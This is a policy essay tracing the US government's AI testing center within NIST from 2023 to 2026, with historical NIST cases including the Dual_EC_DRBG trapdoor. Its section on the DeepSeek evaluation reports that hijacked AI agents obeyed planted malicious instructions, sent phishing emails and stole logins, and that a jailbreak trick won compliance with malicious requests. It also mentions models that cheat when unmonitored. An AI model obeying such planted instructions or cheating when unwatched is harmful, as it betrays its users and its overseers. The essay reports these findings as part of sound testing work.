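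NIST also said in the May announcement that the center had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies these as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said the new terms reflected the Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say what the terms were.

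The wording of the two announcements is the best public clue to whether the contracts changed. The first promised feedback on safety improvements, and the second emphasized national security and product improvements. The contracts may have changed in the same way, or officials may only have changed how they described them. Either way, the Secretary's priorities were enough to reopen the agreements without a change in the law. By 11 May the Commerce Department had also removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

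### Does relying on consent help or hurt?

Aviation provides some evidence that people tell more to a body that cannot punish them. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports with the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's own rules bar it from using the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than a million reports since 1976.

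But pilots have an extra reason to report, because reporting promptly can spare them a penalty from the regulator. AI developers have less to fear from federal regulators, so a promise not to use their information for regulation is worth less to them. They may want other things from the center, such as expert testing, access to classified knowledge about weapons, or goodwill in Washington. OpenAI evidently sees some value in the center, since the Associated Press reported that the company has asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

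The drawback is that testers who need a developer's permission have a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. If they publish an embarrassing report, the developer may share its next model with them late or not at all.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which also lacks direct regulatory powers, shows both the uses and the limits of voluntary testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American center. So testers without legal power can find serious flaws, and developers will sometimes publish them. But in September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let the institute test their new models. It was the second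 time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The companies may have had reasons unrelated to past findings, but either way the institute could not require them to give it access.

There is little direct evidence that the American center has held back findings to please developers. It stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026, but Transformer attributes this to the administration rather than to a company that threatened to withdraw.

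Consent may still affect which models the center criticizes in public. Many leading Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download them, so the center can test them without permission. It can publish a harsh report on one of them without losing access, but a harsh report on an American company's closed model could lead the company to withhold its next one. This gives the center a reason to publish more about foreign models, which also suits a focus on competitiveness. Moving the center out of NIST would not remove this incentive, because any agency that relied on voluntary access would have it. A legal right to test models would do more to reduce it.

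### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, another part of the Commerce Department used the kind of legal power that the center lacks. It ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Hoefer (2026) in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*.

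The order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls under a 2018 law. A US official confirmed that Commerce sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The bureau and NIST both answer to the Secretary of Commerce, but only the bureau can require a company to get a license before it shares a technology with foreigners.

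Accounts of the trigger differ. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, an Amazon researcher had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed the warning to officials. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. The government has not published the letter, so outsiders cannot check either account against it.

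On 26 June news broke that Secretary Lutnick had allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 without a license. Four days later Commerce lifted the controls on both models, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *Anthropic Export Controls*, published by the AZB, a small news site, describes commitments that Anthropic made in return. Anthropic would notify the government of malicious activity involving its models and work with officials on security for future releases, and Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company failed to do so. If that account is right, the department obtained commitments in 18 days that the center could only have requested.

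The center played a minor part. It seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director reportedly briefed officials on the model's abilities or was briefed on them, but the tests had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, and notes that nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the center. The department's technical experts were separate from the people who used its legal power, and no rule required those people to consult the experts.

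Export controls are also poorly suited to making AI safer, because they let the government restrict what foreigners can use but are not designed to prevent misuse or accidents at home. Hoefer also warns that individual enforcement decisions can start to function like rules before the public has had a chance to comment. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

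The episode may have made developers more wary of the center. Anthropic had worked with the US government on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and then the department that houses the center forced Fable offline. There is no sign that the center's tests prompted the order. But a developer could reasonably ask whether test results might reach the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the 2014 limit on regulatory use probably would not prevent that.

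The threat of export controls could also make developers more cooperative. Later in June the government asked OpenAI to limit the early release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, according to The AZB. A company that had just seen Anthropic lose access to its own market would think carefully before refusing. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell what would happen to a developer that declined to take part.

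## What the center did under an unchanged law, 2023 to 2026

Congress did not amend the purposes in section 271 between the center's founding in November 2023 and the end of November 2026. In that time the center worked under two presidents and its official task list changed a great deal, although much of the testing continued.

### The institute under Biden

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It directed NIST to write guidelines for safe AI and for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. It also required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The order did not mention an AI safety institute. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department created the institute separately in November, at Biden's direction.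 The institute was therefore set up by an administrative decision under NIST's existing powers.

In May 2024 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, released a strategic vision for the institute. It started from the propositions that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science, and it set three goals:

1. Advance the science of AI safety.
2. Work out, demonstrate and spread the practices of AI safety.
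3. Support institutions, communities and coordination around AI safety.

The institute tested advanced models before their release, researched technical safeguards and ways to detect AI-generated content, published guidelines, and worked to build an international network of similar institutes. Its mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

Officials in Raimondo's department argued that people would adopt AI faster if they could trust it, which is consistent with section 271. They did not present any of this as a departure from helping industry.

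The institute soon published draft guidance to help developers assess and reduce the risks of their models. NIST still lists the draft among its news items. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests on two American models, which they identified by name as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The institute was also moving toward national security before Biden left office. In October 2024 he signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. The memorandum called for tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The Trump administration's 2025 description of the center repeated those tasks and the phrase "point of contact", so at least some of the later emphasis on security began under Biden.

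### A revoked order and a rewritten contract

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting requirement but did not close the institute, which the Commerce Department had set up separately. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to strengthen the country's dominance in AI in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order also required a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order.

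The new policy reached the institute's outside researchers within weeks. The institute worked with a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits, whose members signed a cooperative research agreement with NIST. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them. NIST instead asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias, for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness. The revised agreement also dropped language about tracing and labeling AI-generated content.

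NIST made this change through a contract, and the public does not know which official chose the words. "Human flourishing" and "economic competitiveness" appear together in Trump's January order, and "human flourishing" does not appear in section 271. The reference to competitiveness in the institute's paperwork therefore probably came from the president's order rather than from NIST's founding law. An official who wanted a legal basis for the change could have cited the 1988 purposes, but there is no sign that anyone needed to.

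### The 2025 task list beside the 2024 goals

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the June 2025 renaming and six tasks for the center in a U.S. Department of Commerce press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He cited no law and explained the change as a correction of the past, in which "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

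| Task | Strategic vision, May 2024 | Task list, June 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Assess present and emerging risks, including before release | Evaluate abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Stayed, with a narrower scope |
| Guidelines | How to test models and reduce risks to safety | How to measure and improve security | Stayed, with security in place of safety |
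| Work with developers | Voluntary testing and research | Voluntary agreements and research | Stayed |
| Work with other agencies | Coordinate on AI safety | Develop and conduct evaluations with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Stayed, with a clearer security focus |
| The science of safety | A goal in its own right | No separate task | Went |
| Harm to individual rights | Part of the mission | Absent | Went |
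| Detecting AI-generated content | Part of the research plan | Absent | Went |
| International work | Build a network of safety institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards | Replaced |
| Foreign AI systems | No separate goal | Assess their abilities, adoption, back doors and covert influence | Added |
| International AI competition | No separate goal | Assess its current state | Added |

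The 2025 statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. It never mentions "competitiveness", although several of the center's tasks serve that goal. The clearest example is the international work, which under Biden was supposed to help other governments' institutes study the same dangers and under Trump is supposed to represent American interests against those governments when they regulate American products. An official could probably justify either task under NIST's broad functions, but the two require quite different priorities.

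The phrase "demonstrable risks" may affect whether the center studies loss of control. The statement's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and testers can already measure a model's skill in all three. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate in advance, so a cautious manager could read the phrase as a reason not to study it. A bolder manager could test for warning signs, such as a model that cheats when it detects no monitoring, and argue that these are demonstrable. The center's post on cheating suggests that at least some staff took the bolder view.

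According to MacKenzie, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported the claim of continuity by pointing to the center's focus on "security vulnerabilities, model evaluation, and risks for both domestic and foreign models". That describes the testing fairly, but it describes the international work poorly and leaves out individual rights. The staff provide better evidence of continuity. In July 2026 two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing and researching frontier models, as it had since its creation. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, was still the center's "head of AI safety" more than a year after it had dropped "safety" from its name.

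The White House added to the list in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, a policy paper that binds officials only as far as the president insists on it. The plan called on the center to evaluate advanced American systems for national security risks and to study Chinese ones. It also recommended that the center work with the Pentagon's research agency on a program to understand what happens inside AI models and keep them under control. Many safety researchers would have welcomed that program in the 2024 vision, since the administration had turned against the vocabulary of AI safety more than its subject matter.

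### The DeepSeek evaluation

The center published its best-known evaluation on 30 September 2025. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose cheap, freely downloadable models had become popular around the world that year. The center compared three of them (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. It ran them on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The main findings were:

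- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cyber tasks, it solved over 20 percent more.
- One of the American models cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely, on average, to obey malicious instructions planted in their way. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
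- With a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives.
- Downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

Lutnick's summary was that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". NIST attributed the evaluation to the AI Action Plan, which directs the center to publish research on advanced Chinese models.

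The results on hijacking and malicious requests are safety findings. A company that gives an AI agent access to its email needs to know how easily a stranger could take over the agent, whatever country the model comes from. The performance, cost and download figures are mostly market information. The cyber scores are both, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is more useful and more dangerous.

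The results depend partly on which models the center compared. All the Chinese models came from one company, DeepSeek. The center left out DeepSeek's V3.2 (Tom's Hardware, 2025), probably because DeepSeek had released it only that week. A more serious problem is that DeepSeek's models are open, whereas GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so the gap in safeguards may reflect that difference as well as the one between China and America. The center also tested gpt-oss, an open American model, which would help to separate the two effects, but NIST's announcement gave averages for the American models and no separate figure for gpt-oss.

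CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report, describes a related limitation more openly. The center's staff tested the safeguards of American models as the public uses them, with the developers' filters on. They downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on the center's own servers, and warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results. This method makes sense for a model that many people will download, but it does not compare one company's finished product with another's.

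The later reports are also evidence that the center doesn't simply favor American firms. In the spring of 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* judged the model to be about eight months behind the frontier. But the center also found it cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American rival, on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The center's 2025 cost comparison had favored the American side. In its GLM-5.2 report, the center called that model's safeguards and security "mixed". None of the public hijacking attacks it tried succeeded, but the model never refused to help build working cyberattacks across ten test tasks.

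My reading would be different if the center had massaged its numbers, but I see no evidence that it did.

The center chose to measure how far the leading Chinese company trailed its American rivals, which reflects a focus on competitiveness. The GLM-5.2 report even gives Z.ai's revenue and stock market value, which help in following a commercial race but not in judging whether the model is dangerous. A center with a safety mission would want the same hijacking and misuse figures for every widely used American model, compared with some acceptable level of risk rather than with a Chinese competitor.

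### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post story summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration over military use of its models. Some senior White House figures reportedly hadn't heard about the appointment beforehand.

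A Commerce Department official gave Mitchell a blander account, saying that the department had "decided to move in a different direction". Her sources said that Burns was still going through onboarding. The accounts differ on whether he had started and who made the decision. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, wrote publicly that Burns had obviously lost the job because of Anthropic. No statute creates the director's post, so none sets a term of office or limits the reasons for dismissal.

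His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research. Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official then said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In April, though, the department had announced Fall as "the next Director" in a statement, quoted by Mitchell, that did not mention a short stay. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the center's acting head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. The department had not done so by 8 November, according to the Associated Press.

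The White House wanted more testing as well as more say over who ran it, so these changes do not simply reflect declining interest in AI risk. The administration signed new testing agreements with developers in May, between Burns's removal and Fall's resignation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. According to Transformer, a loan from a federal technology fund supplemented the center's appropriation, giving it about $15 million to spend in 2026.

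### The halt to published assessments

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. The order directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. This account of the order comes from a letter by Republican Senator Ted Budd, in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

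A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story. The Journal linked the instruction to fears that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center would go on testing and sharing results inside the government. The administration has not published the instruction, and Budd's description of the order does not suggest that it required the pause.

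Secrecy can be reasonable here, because a detailed report on how a model finds flaws in banking software could help criminals as well as banks. But the public loses its main way of checking whether the center is still looking for problems in American models, and whether officials act on what it finds.

Budd objected on grounds of competitiveness. He argued that the center's publications help American researchers and companies, and that its report on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Security officials had pressed for secrecy, while the senator asked for publication to keep America ahead, so a concern for industry does not always work against openness. Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, apparently because he thought they, rather than Lutnick or the director of NIST, were the people to ask.

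Despite the halt, the center released its findings on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt or eased it by then. The full report also gave the public scores for American models, which the center used for comparison. On a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview, a restricted American model, scored 57.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. The center obtained the Mythos score with some of the developer's safeguards switched off.

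The center appears to have stopped publishing regular assessments of the most capable American models. The Associated Press wrote in November that it had "stopped publishing its research", but that overstates the change, since the center issued guidance on AI incidents in October and a draft on measuring uplift in late November. The model assessments are more important for safety than either document.

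### A second new name and a new chain of command

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September 2026. It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on their websites and in other official documents, but not in statutes, according to STL.News (2026). The order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" to Congress within 60 days.

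NIST updated its main AI page the next day. The center took its third name but kept its six tasks. Apart from the new term, the main change to the task list on the center's NIST-maintained page is that it now refers to "NIST staff" instead of the Information Technology Laboratory. Unlike the 2025 renaming, which came with new priorities, this one seems to have changed only the vocabulary.

The reporting lines changed more. A plan reported in October would move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI, according to CNA. Lutnick reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center around April, the month the White House removed Burns.

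It is not clear whether the three officials have moved. In November two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could be a milder version of the same plan or a first step toward it. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. Critics told the AP that politics could now influence or suppress the center's findings, while others thought being closer to Trump might bring it more money and attention. Raman remained the acting director, so the center still formally belonged to NIST.

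Cairncross lost his job on 19 November, after technology failures disrupted air travel and banking, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, temporarily took over his duties, as MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported on 23 November. Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. If the reporting arrangement survived Cairncross's departure, the center's senior staff now report partly to the Director of National Intelligence.

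The task force has 120 days to report on AI risks, including standards for advanced models and the costs of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Counting from the announcement, the deadline is about 1 February 2027. The task force's recommendations could change the center's role again without a new law.

### How much the law explains

NIST housed both an institute devoted to the science of AI safety and a center told to assess international AI competition under the same statutory purposes, so its founding law did not determine either mission. The Biden years are particularly useful evidence, because a law that strongly favored industry should have made it hard to set up a safety institute inside NIST. The Commerce Department set one up within days of Biden's order, and apparently no one asked whether the 1988 purposes allowed it.

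The timing suggests that these changes came from the president rather than the law. Safety disappeared from the consortium's agreement within two months of Trump's inauguration, and from the center's name within five. After Mythos alarmed officials, policy shifted again under the same president, toward more testing in May 2026 and more secrecy in June. The law stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain when these changes happened.

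The law's stated purposes could still explain why the changes were easy. Lutnick rewrote the center's tasks in a press release, and someone at NIST rewrote the consortium's aims in a contract. Neither had to ask Congress or argue that competitiveness was a proper concern for NIST, because the law already made it one. The events are consistent with this weaker influence, but also with the purposes having made no difference. A president determined to change the center might have done so just as quickly if section 271 had never mentioned industry.

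Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the American renaming. The British institute sits in a different kind of department and has no connection to NIST's law, so that law cannot explain its new name. The two renamings suggest a wider political turn from safety toward security. The British institute nevertheless kept a much larger budget, six to eight times that of the American center by the estimates of Transformer and the Associated Press.

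The record is even less informative about whether another American host would have resisted, because there was only one center and it went through only one change of president. The Commerce Department also acted inconsistently. It wrote the 2025 task list, and its Secretary reportedly invited White House officials to help run the center. But it also picked Burns, a researcher from one of the companies most associated with AI safety, and the White House overruled it. The reported order to stop publishing also came from outside the department. A host more committed to safety might have fought harder over Burns or the reports, but the heads of the Energy Department and the NSA also serve at the president's pleasure, and the White House could have pressured them in much the same way.

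## Earlier safety work inside NIST

The center has worked under only two presidents, but NIST has studied dangerous or useless products for most of its history, and its findings have sometimes upset influential people. In 1953 a Commerce Secretary forced out the agency's director over tests of a battery additive. In the 2000s NIST published an encryption standard that probably gave American spies a secret way in. It also investigates fatal building failures under a 2002 law and maintains a voluntary cybersecurity framework that Congress backed in 2014. Specific laws required some of this work but not all of it, so comparing the four cases gives a rough idea of what protects unwelcome findings inside the Department of Commerce.

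### The AD-X2 affair

In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, began selling AD-X2, a powder that he said would revive worn-out car batteries. It consisted mainly of Epsom salt and Glauber's salt, which people had been putting in batteries for decades. The National Bureau of Standards (NIST's name until 1988) had tested such additives since the early 1920s and publicly condemned them in 1925.

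No statute directed the bureau to test battery additives. It tested commercial products mostly for other agencies, such as the Post Office, which pursued mail fraud, and the Federal Trade Commission, which pursued false advertising. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, reports that all the bureau's testing for regulators cost about $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05 percent of its budget.

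Ritchie insisted that AD-X2 was different, and over the next few years more than 20 senators took up his case. In 1952 the bureau's director, Allen Astin, agreed to a test on terms Ritchie had helped to set. Staff put AD-X2 in half the batteries, and only Astin knew which half. A panel that included Ritchie's own people examined plates from ten batteries and could not tell the treated ones from the others. Ritchie then complained about a late change to the rule for adding water and rejected the result.

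In December a Senate committee on small business announced that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had tested AD-X2, and the committee's consultant claimed the results proved the product's value. But MIT's provost had written that his team reached no definite conclusions about AD-X2's commercial value. When the bureau repeated the work, it could confirm only one of the eight effects MIT had reported, which was that nearly flat batteries gave off smaller bubbles while charging slowly.

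In February 1953 the Post Office relied on the bureau's tests to bar Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. Sinclair Weeks, the new Commerce Secretary, got the postmaster general to suspend the order. Weeks had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it, according to the historian Martin (2025). On 24 March his department asked Astin to resign. Weeks complained that the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place" and said he was entitled to choose the heads of his own agencies.

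He seems not to have expected the backlash. Physicists' societies organized a campaign, and a hostile column ran in some 300 newspapers. According to Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*, nearly 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave. The bureau's visiting committee, a group of outside experts that Congress had created to oversee it, demanded Astin's return. Some members had doubted that Astin was the right director and had considered using the dispute to replace him, but they supported his return once they saw what was at stake.

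On 17 April, Weeks let Astin stay on while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests, and on 21 August he confirmed that Astin would remain director. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that the academy's committee called the bureau's tests "excellent" and AD-X2 "without merit". Astin remained director until 1969.

The affair turned out worse for the public than for the bureau, because Ritchie could go on selling AD-X2. The Post Office permanently canceled its fraud order because it could not prove that he meant to deceive anyone, and it cited the Senate committee's view that the product's value was still an open question. The bureau did lose some 2,000 staff to new military laboratories, a transfer that the official history attributes partly to the controversy.

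Weeks acted 35 years before Congress added the competitiveness purposes, so those purposes cannot explain what he did. He also wasn't the first Commerce Secretary to overrule the bureau about a product. In 1945 its director wrote to two magazines to correct their claims about a waterproofing paint called Aquella. The governor of Georgia complained on behalf of people who hoped to distribute the paint, and in 1946 Secretary Henry Wallace retracted the letter. The two secretaries served presidents of different parties, Wallace a Democrat and Weeks a Republican. Businesses evidently knew they could take complaints about the bureau to the Commerce Secretary.

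The Department of Commerce could also control whether the public saw the bureau's findings. The cover of the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), which the bureau finished while Astin's future was still undecided, carries a notice that only the department may release it. In June 1953 the physicist Gaylord Harnwell wrote that Congress should make the bureau an independent agency if its place in the department exposed it to commercial pressure, but Congress kept it in the department.

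The center could hope for a similar rescue, but its position would be weaker. Astin had spent more than 20 years at the bureau, and its laboratories did work that the armed forces needed. Collin Burns had been the center's director for days at most when the White House pushed him out in April 2026, and he did not get his job back.

### Investigating fires and collapses

Fire research is the clearest example of a safety mission inside NIST. Congress gave it a legal basis in 1974 by setting up a Fire Research Center in the bureau to study how to prevent and control fires. Researchers can study burning furniture in a laboratory without anyone's consent, but investigators need consent to enter the site of a real disaster unless the law gives them a right of entry.

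The lack of such a right became obvious after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The engineers who first studied the World Trade Center had trouble getting the blueprints, and scrapyards recycled much of the steel before anyone could examine it. Congress responded with the National Construction Safety Team Act, which became law on 1 October 2002.

The Act authorizes NIST's director to send a team after a building failure that kills many people or easily could have. Its powers, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, are unusual for NIST:

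- Team members may enter the site, inspect records, and test or remove pieces of the building.
- The director may hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas. If someone ignores a subpoena, the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt.
- The team's work takes priority over other federal investigations, except those of the National Transportation Safety Board and those into suspected crimes. In 2022 Congress gave it priority over civil lawsuits too.
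- The director must hold regular public briefings while the investigation goes on.

According to GovInfo, a team must also publish a report within 90 days of completing its investigation, analyzing the likely technical causes and making any recommendations. The Act does not limit how long the investigation itself can take. In late 2025, NIST was still investigating the June 2021 collapse of Champlain Towers South, a Florida apartment building where 98 people died.

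The teams look for technical causes and have no authority to decide who was legally at fault. Under a separate section of the U.S. Code, "no part of any report" they produce may serve as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. An engineer who admits a mistake to NIST therefore does not have to worry that a plaintiff's lawyer will read the team's conclusions to a jury. The protection does not cover the underlying facts, which lawyers can try to get in other ways.

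NIST began investigating the World Trade Center on 21 August 2002, shortly before the Act passed, and Congress extended the new powers to that work. About 200 experts took part, more than half of them from outside NIST. They interviewed more than 1,000 people, reviewed about 7,000 photographs and examined 236 pieces of steel. NIST published its final report on the two towers in October 2005. It was about 10,000 pages long and contained 30 recommendations.

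One finding from NIST's World Trade Center investigation led to a change in building codes. The investigators concluded that the aircraft had knocked fireproofing off the steel, and that the towers would probably have stayed up if less of it had come loose. They recommended better standards for how firmly fireproofing sticks. NIST could not make anyone adopt such standards, so it took its proposals to the International Code Council, a private association whose model code most states and cities use as the basis for their own.

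For the 2009 edition of its codes, the council approved 23 changes based on the recommendations. Fireproofing had to bond nearly three times as strongly as before in new buildings between 75 and 420 feet tall, and about seven times as strongly in taller ones. New buildings over 420 feet also needed an additional stairway. Building owners fought that requirement because a stairway takes up space they could rent out, and the federal government's own property agency sided with them. The requirement survived, although developers can avoid it by installing elevators designed for evacuation.

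It took about seven years to get from the wreckage to the 2009 codes, which applied only where a state or city adopted them. This is a slow way to make buildings safer, but the owners argued their case before the code council, after NIST had published its evidence, whereas Ritchie had been able to take his to the Commerce Secretary.

The Act is probably the best model in NIST's law for the powers an AI center could have if it were established in statute. A similar law for AI could let the center's testers demand logs and model access after a serious incident, require them to publish a report, and keep that report out of damages suits. It would not help much with testing before release, since the construction law applies only after something has gone wrong.

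The Act also does not guarantee that an investigation will happen. The director "is authorized" to set up a team and must deploy it within 48 hours "to the maximum extent practicable." NIST used the Act five times in its first two decades, so the director has wide discretion over which disasters qualify. There is no sign that a Commerce Secretary has tried to stop one of these investigations, so the wording has not been tested against such an attempt.

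### A random number standard with a probable trapdoor

Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make from numbers that nobody else can guess. They usually get these numbers from a generator, a program that stretches a small amount of real randomness into a long stream. Someone who can predict the stream can work out the keys and read the messages.

In 2006, NIST published a standard that offered four random number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones. The generator uses two public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible.

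Suppose the generator's secret internal number is *s*. Slightly simplified, it publishes *s* × Q as its output and uses *s* × P to set its next internal number. This is safe if P and Q have no known relationship. But whoever chooses them can pick a secret number *d* and set P = *d* × Q. That person can then multiply any output by *d*:

*d* × (*s* × Q) = *s* × (*d* × Q) = *s* × P

The result reveals the generator's next internal number, which is enough to compute all later output. The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, so an attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. The stream still looks unpredictable to anyone without *d*.

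The NSA supplied the recommended P and Q. NIST learned in 2005 that P and Q could be chosen to create a trapdoor, and it added a method for generating other values. But it kept recommending the NSA's values, and products had to include them to pass NIST's validation program. In 2006, researchers found that the output was slightly biased. Discarding more bits would have removed the bias and, as it turned out, made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

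These details come from *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review by the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), the modern successor to the committee that defended Astin. NIST's staff told VCAT's experts that they had kept the algorithm unchanged because the Defense Department was already using it and a trapdoor seemed unlikely. The staff admitted that they had asked whether there was a trapdoor when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

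The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required NIST to consult the NSA when it wrote security standards for civilian agencies, to avoid conflicting standards and duplicated work. This made some sense, since the NSA had far more cryptographers and had strengthened earlier standards. But the duty to consult did not oblige NIST to include Dual_EC.

A 1989 agreement between NIST and the NSA went further than the later statute by sending some unresolved disputes to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and possibly on to the president. NIST could not act until they settled the dispute. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the review panel, thought a reader could have taken this to give the NSA a veto. The agencies replaced the agreement in 2010, after the standard came out.

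Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a program to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. This is strong circumstantial evidence, though no one has published the secret number *d*. Felten believed NIST had acted in good faith, but wrote that it "failed to exercise independent judgment". Another panel member, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers so it would not depend on the NSA's advice.

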